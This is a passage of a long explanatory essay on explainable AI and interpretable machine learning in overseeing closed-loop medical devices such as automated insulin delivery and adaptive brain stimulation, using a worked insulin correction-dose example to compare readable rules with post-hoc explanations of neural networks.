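# Explainable AI and interpretable machine learning in the oversight of systems that act on the human body

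## Which learning systems act on the body, and what does it mean to oversee one?

Interpretable machine learning and explainable AI both address the problem that people often cannot tell why a machine-learning model produced its output. A person can follow an interpretable model's rule from inputs to output. A black-box model has a rule that is too complex to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Explainable AI methods produce an account of such a model's outputs afterwards. Understanding models' outputs has become more pressing in medicine as software has moved from reading scans to treating people. Some systems set insulin doses, adjust electrical stimulation of the brain, recommend drugs in intensive care or issue prescriptions. Many ethicists and engineers think nobody should rely on such systems unless people can understand why the systems act as they do.

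### How a model is trained, and whether it goes on changing

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A computer trains it by running the function on recorded examples, comparing the outputs with the right answers and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error, often millions of times. Nobody writes the resulting rule. A seizure detector can learn from brain recordings that clinicians have labelled as seizure or no seizure. Good labels are harder to get for other conditions. Marks, van Rheede and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation*, contrast the yes-or-no label of a seizure with pain, which can only be rated on a scale of subjective severity. Because implants have little memory and battery to spare, developers can train a model on outside computers and load the finished parameters into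 the device.

A locked model finishes training before release and then gives the same output for the same input every time. The manufacturer may still replace it with a new version, which in the United States can happen under a plan agreed beforehand with the regulator. A continually learning model keeps adjusting its parameters after release, so the rule it applies may no longer be the one that was tested. Approval procedures fit such models badly. *From Neural Sensing to Stimulation* (Ruiz-Mateos Serrano, Troughton and colleagues, 2025) points out that regulators designed these procedures for fixed algorithms.

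A system can be adaptive without learning. A stimulator that raises its current whenever a brain signal rises is adapting its output, but the rule it follows may never change. The RNS System, an epilepsy implant made by NeuroPace, is an in-between case. It can compare a short window of brain activity with a long-running baseline, so its threshold for detecting a seizure changes with the patient's brain activity while the formula for the threshold stays the same. Its design also allows researchers to revise the control rule using data pooled from many patients and send the revision to the implants.

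According to Marks and colleagues, the neurostimulators now available contain no embedded AI and run mostly short rules. Research is well ahead of the market. Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2026), in *Explainability in AI-enabled medical neurotechnology*, found 161 studies of closed-loop neurotechnology that used AI or some other complex algorithm, with the yearly count reaching 32 in 2024. But 63 of the studies involved healthy volunteers, and 53 reported samples of fewer than five people. The debate about learning systems in brain implants is therefore largely about devices that are not yet on the market.

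### The control loop

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines the kind of machine at issue, the closed-loop device, in *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). Such a device automatically adjusts or maintains a variable of the body by delivering or removing energy or a substance, using feedback from a sensor that measures the body. The definition covers ventilators that set oxygen according to the patient's blood saturation and anaesthesia machines that adjust a drug's dose according to brain activity.

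Automated insulin delivery is the most mature example, and over a million people depend on it. In type 1 diabetes, the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. A sensor under the skin takes a reading every few minutes, and software uses the signal to estimate blood glucose. The estimate is imperfect because the signal is noisy and delayed. Many controllers also estimate where glucose is heading and how much of the earlier insulin is still working. The control algorithm compares the glucose estimate with a target, called the setpoint, and computes a dose from the difference. A pump then delivers the dose without anyone approving it. Glucose responds over the following hours, while the sensor takes new readings and the cycle repeats.

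The loop is not quite closed, however. *What Would a Fully Closed-Loop System Do for Type 1 Diabetes?* (HCPLive, 2026) explains that users still have to announce meals, exercise and even sleep. Engineers therefore call these systems hybrid. Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes a new consensus framework from the charity Breakthrough T1D that sets out what a system must achieve to count as fully closed-loop. Bellini (2026), also in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports a feasibility trial of a new algorithm, MiniMed Vivera, in 24 adults over three consecutive three-week phases. Early data suggest that it may hold glucose on target without meal announcements, but a trial this small can justify little more than a larger one. Removing announcements also means that users no longer give the algorithm information it could not measure itself.

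Deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, is an example of open-loop control, the alternative to a closed loop. A surgeon places electrodes in the brain, a clinician sets the current, and the device delivers that current continuously until the next appointment. Feedback comes through the patient's account of the past weeks and the clinician's judgement, which is why Marks, Piper and colleagues call this arrangement "clinician-in-the-loop" in *Challenges and Opportunities for Physiologically Controlled Therapy in Neural Systems*.

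Adaptive deep brain stimulation uses the same electrodes to stimulate the brain and to record the summed activity of nearby neurons. The device adjusts stimulation according to the recorded power in the beta band, roughly 13 to 30 cycles per second, which tends to be high when movement is slow. The earliest controllers raised or lowered stimulation when beta power crossed a single threshold. Later ones use two thresholds and hold the current steady when beta power is between them. The signal is hard to measure because it is only about a millionth of a volt and the heartbeat produces interference in the same band.

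In the pivotal trial that Marks and colleagues summarise, patients had 1.3 more hours a day of "on" time with the two-threshold version than with standard stimulation. "On" time is when medication and stimulation keep symptoms under control. The 13 to 15 percent savings in electrical energy were not statistically significant. Marks and colleagues include employees of Medtronic, which makes such stimulators, but they describe the gains as moderate, which seems fair given the numbers.

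### Degrees of autonomy

Decision support systems recommend actions, and a person decides whether to carry them out. Software in an intensive care unit might recommend a dose of a drug that raises blood pressure, and a physician gives that dose, changes it or ignores the recommendation. A bad recommendation harms the patient only if somebody follows it.

In a closed loop within limits, the clinician chooses the setpoint, the highest and lowest permitted doses and the basic control rules, and the device then works unattended within those settings. Marks and colleagues describe this as a change from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, who watches logs and alerts and meets the patient regularly. They insist that the clinical team remains just as responsible, even though it intervenes less often. Patients usually keep some control too. For example, someone with the epilepsy implant can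 normally suspend stimulation by holding a magnet near it.

Systems still rarely act without a clinician. In October 2026 Utah launched a one-year pilot in which a platform from the company Nolla Health issues initial prescriptions for topical acne treatments (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The same software therefore begins as decision support and ends close to full autonomy, even if the model doesn't change. The service starts at $4.99 a month, which would pay for little of a physician's time.

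People often confuse autonomy with loop-closing. A system that prescribes a cream with no clinician present acts once, while an insulin pump acts all day within bounds a clinician has set. It is far from obvious that the prescription is riskier.

### What is different about a body

When a sensor measures physiology, Lenz, in *Keeping the Patient in the Loop*, observes, the patient becomes part of the control system. The consequences are easiest to see in a toy calculation. Let *x* be the distance of glucose above its target, and suppose the pump gives extra insulin in proportion to it, an amount *kx*. If each unit of insulin lowers glucose by *b* before the next reading, then the next distance is

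*x* − *bkx* = (1 − *bk*)*x*.

With *bk* = 0.5 the distance halves at every step, which is what a designer wants. If someone four times as sensitive to insulin uses the same pump, *bk* = 2, the factor is −1, and glucose swings above and below the target by the same amount forever. With any greater sensitivity the swings grow. Delay makes this worse. If the controller works from a reading that is one step old, the swings start to grow once *bk* passes 1, a limit already reached by a patient twice as sensitive as the first. Real controllers have more safeguards, such as keeping count of insulin that has yet to act. But controllers in general can become unstable through their own corrections for deviations from the setpoint, and Marks, Piper and colleagues list this among the main risks of closing a loop.

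The example shows that a wrong dose, unlike a wrong diagnosis made from a scan, alters the next measurement, so the algorithm computes its next dose from a body it has already disturbed. It also shows why a rule that is safe for one person may be unsafe for another. The FDA asks manufacturers to allow for differences between patients and for changes within the same patient, such as those due to disease progression, daily rhythms, meals and other drugs. More treatment does not always produce more effect. Stimulating the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, can suppress abnormal activity, but slightly too much stimulation can provoke it.

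Overseers also have little time to intervene. Stimulation reaches tissue immediately. An insulin pump can stop delivery but cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, and an excessive dose can make a person confused or unconscious before a clinician has seen any data.

Implants also pose long-term problems. Patients tend to receive pacemakers late in life, but someone with epilepsy or obsessive-compulsive disorder may carry a stimulator for decades. If it fails, removing or replacing it requires another invasive procedure. If the company stops supporting it, the device may stay in the body without updates or repair, which Ruiz-Mateos Serrano and colleagues call "abandonware", a term borrowed from software.

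### Who oversees, and when

Overseeing such a system means being able to find out whether it is acting acceptably, and to change or stop it if it is not. Different people do this at different times and need to know different things.

Before release, developers and regulators have to find out how the device will behave across its whole intended population, including the worst cases, and which data trained any model inside it. The FDA also wants manufacturers to identify where the device departs from accepted care, for instance by using one measured variable where clinicians would assess the whole patient. Much of this information comes from simulation, bench tests and trials. An insulin controller typically needs a three-month trial with hundreds of people, which will reveal common failures but can easily miss a rare combination of circumstances. The FDA's guidance, which is not binding, makes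 no specific recommendations on machine learning and advises manufacturers to discuss their design and test plans with the agency.

Clinicians and patients using a device have narrower and more urgent questions. They need to know whether its measurement is believable, what it is doing now, what it will do next, and whether someone should step in. The international standard for closed-loop devices requires an interface to convey the system's "current state, mode, and intent" in a way that fits the operator's mental model of how the system behaves. Automation tends to weaken that model. The FDA warns that users may trust a device without checking it, watch it less closely, lose track of the patient's condition, and forget how to make the decision themselves.

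One spinal cord stimulator for chronic pain shows the clinician a live trace of the nerve response, the estimated size of that response, the target and the current. From these, the clinician can see whether the control loop recovers quickly when the patient moves, or whether it overshoots. The clinician can therefore learn a good deal about what the loop does without reading the algorithm.

After a patient is harmed, investigators have to work out what the sensor reading was, which version of the model was running, what dose it computed, what the device delivered, and whether a different dose would have prevented the harm. Logs supply much of this if they are kept long enough. The epilepsy implant stores up to 32 minutes of brain recording, a day or two of time-stamped events and 28 days of hourly counts, so an investigator who arrives late may find little more than the counts. In insulin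 systems, the sensor, algorithm and pump can come from separate companies. Marks and colleagues report that it can be difficult to locate the source of a fault or establish which company is responsible, and they describe very high rates of adverse events and recalls once these systems are on the market. If the model has kept learning since the event, the version that caused the harm may no longer exist unless someone saved a copy.

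Logs and trials show what a system did, but many writers think that overseers also need to know why. Ruiz-Mateos Serrano and colleagues hold that users and clinicians must be able to "understand, audit, and intervene" in a device's behaviour over time. Schopp and colleagues go further and call explainability an "ethical and epistemological imperative". They argue that a black-box model prevents clinicians from validating its results independently, leaves patients without the reasons for a treatment they must consent to, and makes regulators' work harder. Yet only 14 of the 161 studies they reviewed used any method of explanation. They also acknowledge that hardly anyone in the field has measured what explanations achieve, so the imperative currently rests more on argument than on evidence. A testable version of this claim is that developers, regulators, clinicians, patients and investigators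 cannot adequately oversee a system that acts on the body unless they can understand the model inside it.

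## How does interpretable machine learning differ from explainable AI?

Interpretable machine learning and explainable AI differ in where the explanation comes from. In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) write that an interpretable model uses the same function to produce the output and to explain it, and users can know that function in advance for every possible input. They describe explainable AI as using a black-box function to produce the output and a second algorithm to search for a simpler function with similar outputs.

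Developers train the second algorithm to imitate the black box, using the black box's predictions rather than the original patient data. If a dosing network calculates too high an insulin dose for some kind of patient, a good imitation will too. The imitation is often accurate only for cases similar to the one being explained. Nobody uses it to set the dose, because it is typically less accurate than the network.

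A model is interpretable if a person can understand it with reasonable effort. Babic and colleagues give the examples of a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and a classification tree, which sorts cases by a series of splits. Even a linear model takes some background to read, and people can misread it.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, draws nearly the same line. She calls a model interpretable if it is "constrained in model form", which means that developers limit the functions training can produce so that the model is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the subject. For example, they might allow only functions in which the dose never falls as glucose rises. A model under such a light constraint could still be hard to follow. Her spectrum extends from models like this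 to ones in which a reader can see how all the variables work together. A model can also be a black box because it is kept secret, so even a one-line formula is a black box to a hospital that cannot see it.

Rudin prefers interpretable models mainly because post-hoc explanations cannot be completely faithful to the models they explain. If an explanation matched the model on every input, it would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

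She adds that an explanation can match a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model made them. Models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again mostly use age and criminal history, not race. But both are correlated with race in the data, so an explanation built on race could reproduce the predictions fairly well and lead a judge to believe, wrongly, that the model flagged someone for being black. Rudin would call these "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

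The 90 percent argument applies only to an explanation offered as a stand-in for the whole model. A narrower statement, such as what a network recommends at a glucose of 180, can be incomplete and still exactly true, and anyone can check it by running the network. The argument about race is harder to answer, because even complete agreement between outputs doesn't show which inputs the original model used.

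### One correction dose, two ways

Suppose a patient's glucose is 220 milligrams per decilitre and the target is 120. A simple rule for the extra insulin needed to bring it down is

correction dose = (glucose − target) / correction factor − insulin still active.

The correction factor is how much one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose, say 50. If half a unit from an earlier dose is still working, the rule gives (220 − 120)/50 − 0.5 = 1.5 units.

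Working dose calculators use slightly longer versions. *AIDCare*, a proof of concept for diabetes software, adds a term for the carbohydrate in a meal and keeps the dose between zero and a maximum. Only clinicians can change the patient's settings, which greatly affect the dose. *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Treatment Adjustment to Exercise in Type 1 Diabetes* uses a correction factor of 20 for its "typical" person, which would turn the same excess glucose into 5 units instead of 2, before subtracting active insulin.

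Suppose a neural network recommends 1.9 units for the same patient. A separate method ranks current glucose as the strongest influence on that output, followed by how fast glucose is rising, active insulin, and the time of day.

| A clinician's question | Readable rule | Network with a ranked list |
|---|---|---|
| What would the dose be at a glucose of 180? | (180 − 120)/50 − 0.5 = 0.7 units | The list gives no answer; someone has to run the network again |
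| Below what glucose is there no correction? | 145, where the two terms cancel | Finding out takes many runs |
| Did the earlier insulin count? | Yes, it took off 0.5 units | It had some influence, of unknown size |
| Does the dose allow for exercise? | No, the rule has no term for it | Unclear: exercise may be absent from the inputs or just low in the ranking |
| What if one unit really lowers this patient's glucose by 100? | The dose should be 0.5 units, so 1.5 is three times too much | The list gives no answer |
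| What mattered most this time? | Excess glucose, which added 2 units | Current glucose, if the list is faithful |

The list does not show what the network would recommend at 180 because it describes one output at one glucose level. Two networks could both recommend 1.9 units at 220, with identical lists, and then recommend 1.1 and 1.8 units at 180. Feature attribution would put a number on each influence, but those numbers would be shares of the 1.9 units and would not show how quickly the dose changes with glucose. A clinician who can enter 180 and run the network again will see what it recommends at that level, and Babic and colleagues favour giving users this kind of access. But the clinician would need a new run for each case, while the rule covers all of them.

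People also tend to ask why one thing happened instead of another, as Miller (2017) found in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on how people explain things to one another. A clinician who knows the rule will want to know why the network recommended 1.9 units instead of 1.5. A reasonable guess is that the extra 0.4 units come from how fast glucose is rising, which is second on the list and absent from the rule. The list can't confirm this, because it ranks the inputs against each other and does not compare the two doses. The clinician could test the guess by running the network with glucose held steady and seeing whether the recommendation falls to about 1.5.

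Even so, if glucose is climbing fast, the patient may well need 1.9 rather than 1.5, and the rule can't allow for that. Rudin distinguishes understanding how a model works from understanding how the world works. Anyone can see from the formula what the 50 does, but not whether 50 is the right value for this patient.

### How "explainable AI" got its name

Early AI systems mostly worked by logical inference and could print out their steps. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, recall that these printouts did not meet users' needs, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation by itself. The systems were also too brittle for real-world problems. The methods that overtook them, such as neural networks, performed far better but left no readable steps.

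DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, responded with a four-year programme that began in May 2017. It chose "explainable" over "interpretable" and "transparent" because it wanted people to understand systems through effective explanations, and because its researchers were interested in the psychology of explaining. DARPA defines an explainable system as one that can give its rationale, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. A ranked list does not meet the last condition if a clinician cannot use it to predict the dose at 180.

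DARPA also used the term "explainable AI" more broadly than Babic and colleagues do. It pursued three strategies: changing deep neural networks so that they learn more explainable features, training interpretable models, and experimenting on black-box models to infer an approximate, readable version. Only the last is explainable AI in Babic and colleagues' sense. Yet Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) hold in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that the programme brought post-hoc methods into the mainstream and left interpretable designs as something of an afterthought.

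Rudin thinks the widespread belief that more interpretable models are less accurate discouraged researchers from trying to build them. A chart in DARPA's announcement of its explainable AI programme illustrated this belief, but Rudin objects that the chart was not based on data. Gunning and Aha call their own version of the chart "notional".

### The dispute over terms

Afroogh and colleagues adopt definitions close to those of Babic and colleagues. Interpretable AI is a "glass-box" model that developers and subject experts can understand directly, while explainable AI uses a second, approximate model or a measure of each variable's importance. Afroogh and colleagues add that opacity depends on the observer, so a model may be clear to its developers and opaque to a physician. Their definition of explainable AI also specifies that the second model is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.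 This builds a criticism of explainable AI into its definition, because an explanation that was proven completely faithful would no longer count as explainable AI.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the words differently. In its *AI RMF 1.0*, a framework for managing the risks of AI, explainability concerns the mechanisms by which a system operates (the "how"), and interpretability concerns what its output means given the system's purpose (the "why"). NIST refers readers to Broniatowski's *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which illustrates the difference with a car's "check engine" light. The explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

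On these definitions, an explanation of the network's recommendation would describe how it turned the inputs into 1.9 units. An interpretation might be that glucose is moderately high and still rising, so a small correction is needed. A network whose workings nobody can follow could therefore be interpretable in NIST's sense, if its outputs came with a good statement of what they mean. For Babic and colleagues, the correction formula is a clear case of an interpretable model, but it is closer to what NIST calls an explanation.

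In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, the physicists Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) propose almost the reverse. They use interpretability to mean understanding a model's structure, and explainability to mean connecting that structure to knowledge of the subject. Newton's law of gravitation would therefore be just as interpretable with the wrong value for the gravitational constant. In the insulin rule, interpretability means seeing that the formula divides excess glucose by a number, and explainability means recognising that number as the patient's sensitivity to insulin. Because explainability in this sense depends on interpretability, they conclude that models which are explainable but not interpretable generally do not exist, whereas Babic and colleagues think explainable AI is only for such models.

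Many researchers use the two terms interchangeably. A survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), describes the difference but states that it will use both terms "loosely and interchangeably". Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who study or build language software, and seven considered the terms interchangeable. But ten connected explainability with a model's outputs, regardless of its inner workings, and ten connected interpretability with the model itself. With only 15 interviewees, some of the seven must also have given at least one of the terms a narrower meaning.

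Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three views in the literature and no consensus. Some authors think a transparent model can explain its outputs by default. Others think explainable models are always interpretable, but interpretable models do not always yield valid explanations. The rest do not distinguish between interpretability and explainability. Zhong did not sample the literature in a way that could show which view is most common.

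### Are neural networks explainable already?

Some philosophers think the debate has misused the word "explain". In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that neural networks are explainable in the same sense as any other scientific phenomenon. Their example is an 18-layer network that grades the density of breast tissue from mammograms. Its grade for an image can be deduced from the numbers that encode the image, all the network's weights, the way its layers connect, and the rule that it picks the most probable category. On one standard account in the philosophy of science, explaining an event means deducing it from laws and observed facts, so this deduction is an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues reach the same conclusion using three other accounts, based on statistical laws, causal processes and mechanisms.

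Extra layers make the deduction longer and harder to understand, but it is still a deduction. Understanding depends on the person as well as the explanation. Erasmus and colleagues therefore define interpretation as turning an explanation into another one that is easier to understand, for instance by restricting it to one patient or by approximating it. By their definition, the ranked list of influences on the insulin dose, a typical product of explainable AI, would be an interpretation.

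Other philosophers object that an explanation fails if it gives its audience no understanding. Erasmus and colleagues reply that people can explain things they do not understand, and that doing so is often part of learning. They seem right about what the word means, but a printout of every multiplication that led to 1.9 units would be a complete explanation that no clinician could use. Erasmus and colleagues accept this and conclude that people should ask for understanding instead.

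### Where mechanistic interpretability falls

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts, such as its neurons and layers, work together to produce an output. In the dosing network, researchers might look for a group of neurons whose activity follows the amount of active insulin, change that activity, and see whether the recommended dose falls.

This work does not fit neatly into either of the categories that Babic and colleagues distinguish. Like post-hoc explanation, it starts after the network has been trained, but it examines the network's own computation and does not have to fit a second function to the outputs. Gambhir and colleagues class it as interpretability, which in their scheme can come after training. Afroogh and colleagues call it an "explanation attempt", but their definition of an "interpretation attempt", an effort to understand how a model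 works from the inside, seems to describe it better.

Finding the neurons that track active insulin would reveal something true about the network, but not the dose at 180. A full account of the network could in principle make a black-box model interpretable, but only if a person could follow it. Afroogh and colleagues caution that the internal logic these methods uncover may itself be complex.

### What a demand for "explainability" gets

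The dispute has practical consequences when a contract uses the word "explainable". A hospital might buy dosing software on condition that it is explainable, with no further detail. The supplier could meet the condition in Babic and colleagues' sense by delivering the network with its ranked list. NIST's definition would require a description of how the system works, suited to the reader's role, and a ranked list provides little of that. Gambhir and colleagues' sense would require someone to show how the network's workings relate to known physiology. A supplier who took Erasmus and colleagues literally could send a file of weights. Each supplier could claim in good faith to have met the condition, and the clinician might still not know what the dose would be at 180.

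Asking for an "interpretable" model instead would be clearer to readers of Rudin, but Babic and colleagues point out that a general requirement of interpretability would mean giving up deep learning and any benefits it brings. They also note that, for the black-box models already in medical use, a requirement to explain is in practice a requirement for post-hoc explanations, which they oppose.

Regulation has the same difficulty. Zhong notes that the European Union's data-protection and AI laws do not require the same kind of explanation for every output. Dhaini and colleagues interviewed industry practitioners, who had trouble working out what new rules required of them and wanted precise specifications.

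A US credit regulation that Broniatowski quotes is more precise. It requires a lender who turns down an application to disclose the principal reasons and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". An explanation like the one in Rudin's example, which names race when the model used age and criminal history, would not meet this requirement, however well it reproduced the model's predictions.

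A contract for dosing software could be equally specific. It could require that a clinician can find the dose for any glucose level before accepting a recommendation, and that investigators receive the function itself after an injury. The correction rule already meets the first requirement, and the network could meet it with a screen that lets the clinician change the glucose value and rerun the network. Both suppliers could meet the second requirement, but investigators would be able to read only the correction rule.

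## What makes a model's inference graspable to a person?

The insulin correction rule is easy to follow partly because it is short. A formula with 60 terms would use the same arithmetic, but no clinician could work through it during a consultation. Researchers have therefore proposed criteria for when a person can grasp how a model reached its output, and ways to test whether a model or explanation meets them.

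### The whole model, its parts and its training

By the strictest criterion, a model is graspable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton (2016) calls this simulatability in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. The correction rule passes easily, since it needs only two subtractions and a division. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but people's mental capacity is limited enough to keep its range of meanings narrow. He concludes that no type of model is inherently interpretable, since a compact neural network may be more transparent than a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules.

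A person can sometimes follow how a model reached one output without reading the whole model. A decision tree with ten levels of yes-or-no questions can have 1,024 end points, but following one patient through it takes only ten questions. A clinician checking one dose needs only that path, while a regulator who wants to know every dose the tree could recommend has to read the whole tree.

No standard test of simulatability exists. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey that asked people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and counted the correct answers. Other researchers do not test people. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which still uses Lipton's criteria, limits the depth of ordinary decision trees to ensure simulatability. This method is easy to apply and repeat, but it assumes that trees are hard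 to follow because of their depth.

Lipton's next criterion, decomposability, requires every input, parameter and calculation to have its own meaning. For example, the 50 in the correction rule stands for the patient's sensitivity to insulin. The survey tested this criterion with questions about how a formula behaves as one variable moves through a range. Lipton warns that such meanings can be fragile. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, so someone could read that weight correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines.

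Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method instead of the finished model. It is tested by proof, so it needs no human subjects. Training a linear model provably leads to a single best solution, even on unseen data. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep networks. The difference matters most for a device that keeps learning after release, because each new version may act before anyone inspects it.

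*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* treats the three criteria as nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That seems too strong. If a supplier relabelled the correction rule's inputs *x* and *y* without saying what they measured, a clinician could still compute the dose but would not know what any part of the formula meant.

### Four principles from NIST

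Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST report, start from the person who receives the explanation. They propose that an explainable system should:

- supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes;
- give explanations that the intended audience understands;
- give explanations that correctly reflect how it produced the output;
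- operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

A requirement to supply reasons is weak by itself, because a false or unreadable explanation would satisfy it. Researchers test whether people understand an explanation by asking them to predict the system's output, timing them, or having them rate the explanation. To test whether the explanation is accurate, researchers often remove the inputs it ranks highest and measure how much the output changes.

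The last principle, which Phillips and colleagues call knowledge limits, concerns whether the system should produce an output at all. Their example is software that identifies birds. It should report that it found no bird when given a picture of an apple, and that the image is too poor to name the species when the bird is blurred. A similar case arises with an insulin controller when the sensor reading drops from 220 to 60 within five minutes. A faulty sensor is far more likely than a real fall, so the controller should report a sensor problem instead of treating the reading as the true glucose level.

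Phillips and colleagues knew of so little work on testing knowledge limits that they left it out of their review of evaluation methods. An obvious test would be to give a system cases it wasn't designed for and count how many it declines. Knowledge limits may be the most useful of the four principles for a device that gives doses without anyone approving each one.

### Brevity, stability and contrast

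Short explanations are easier to take in, and sometimes they are necessary. Phillips and colleagues cite the US weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which leaves out the forecasters' reasons so that a wide audience can act quickly. But shortening an explanation makes it less accurate. Someone might explain the 1.5-unit correction dose by saying that glucose is 100 above target. That is true, but a reader who knew only that and the correction factor would expect 2 units, because the explanation leaves out the insulin still working.

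Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest measuring an explanation's length in "cognitive chunks", its basic units, rather than in words. What counts as a chunk depends on the reader. A neurologist can treat "neurological disorder" as one chunk, but a patient would need a list of diseases. Doshi-Velez and Kim also expect experts to prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms what they know over a smaller, more opaque one.

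Explanations should be stable, meaning that a slight change in the input should not greatly change the explanation. Lipton warns that a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, can look very different after a single pixel moves. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) state the assumption behind stability tests: if a model gives similar outputs for similar inputs, it must have reasoned similarly, so the explanations should be similar too.

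This assumption can fail even for a simple rule. Suppose the correction rule has a maximum dose of 4 units, and half a unit of insulin is still active. At a glucose of 344, the rule gives 3.98 units, which is explained by the patient's glucose and active insulin. If glucose rises to 346, the rule gives 4 units, and the explanation becomes the maximum dose. Both explanations are correct, although they differ and the dose has barely changed. An unstable explanation is therefore worth investigating, but the instability doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong.

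A contrastive explanation covers why the system recommended this dose and not another. A counterfactual explanation does this by giving the smallest change to the inputs that would have produced a different output. For example, the correction dose would have been 1 unit instead of 1.5 if glucose had been 195, or if a whole unit of insulin had still been active instead of half. Which change is smaller depends on how one compares milligrams of glucose with units of insulin. Researchers can test whether people understand the contrast by giving them an input, an output and an explanation, then asking what would have to change to produce a different output. Contrastive explanations are not always easier to follow. Phillips and colleagues point to evidence that people may find it easier to understand why a system did something than why it did not.

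### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on separating the two, because an explanation can have either quality without the other. Their example is a second model trained on human-written explanations to put a first model's decisions into words. If developers trained such a model on endocrinologists' notes and attached it to the dosing network, it would produce the reasons an endocrinologist might give for 1.9 units, even if the network had calculated the dose in some other way.

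People also give plausible explanations that don't reflect their real reasons. Lipton points to evidence that college admissions decisions credited to virtues such as "leadership" often disguised racial or gender discrimination. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it to understand a prediction of reoffending.

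Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that nobody can judge faithfulness by reading an explanation. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so asking doctors to rate explanations measures plausibility instead. The argument is convincing for black-box models but does not apply to the correction rule, where anyone can check by subtraction that active insulin reduced the dose by half a unit. But Jacovi and Goldberg do not exempt every model labelled "interpretable". Many researchers treated attention weights, which set how much each part of the input counts in some networks, as a readable account of the network's reasoning until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness.

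An explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful to how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although every explanation was false. A hospital might reasonably want such a warning, but an investigator who relied on the highlights to find out what went wrong would be misled.

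Jacovi and Goldberg, like Rudin, do not expect explanations of black-box models to be perfectly faithful. They propose measuring how faithful an explanation is for particular models or ranges of input. For example, an explanation of the dosing network might be reliable for glucose between 100 and 250 but unreliable above that. Researchers have not settled how to measure faithfulness. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), current tests rely on different indirect measures, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

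Plausibility and faithfulness may go together to some extent. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports that language models whose explanations scored higher on plausibility also tended to score higher on faithfulness, though it cautions that the sample was small. GPT-4o, another language model, judged plausibility. Even a strong correlation across models would not show a clinician whether a particular explanation is faithful.

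### Three ways to test a criterion

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of interpretability by who takes part and what they do. In the most realistic kind, experts perform the real task. For example, endocrinologists might set doses with and without an explanation, and researchers would compare their errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that explanations written by people should serve as a baseline.

A cheaper way to test explanations is to give lay people a simplified task. They might see an input and an explanation and have to predict the model's output, perhaps within a time limit. This lets researchers use large samples and change one feature of an explanation at a time.

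The cheapest kind of evaluation uses a formal proxy, such as the number of rules or the depth of a tree, instead of human participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model. Some researchers now use language models instead of people in prediction tests, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the language models can make predictions without using the explanation, in which case a high score is little evidence that the explanation would help a person.

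In *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025) advise against relying on lay people to evaluate explanations in medicine and would accept them as proxies only for early prototypes. In the 31 evaluations they reviewed, explanations generally raised clinicians' trust and diagnostic confidence, and often increased their mental workload. But these studies typically involved fewer than 25 clinicians, so they could easily miss an effect on uncommon but dangerous errors. Lay experiments are less realistic, but they can be large enough to detect such effects.

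### Do people who can predict a model also catch its mistakes?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiments on this question. In four experiments with preregistered hypotheses, 3,800 lay participants in the United States estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear model.

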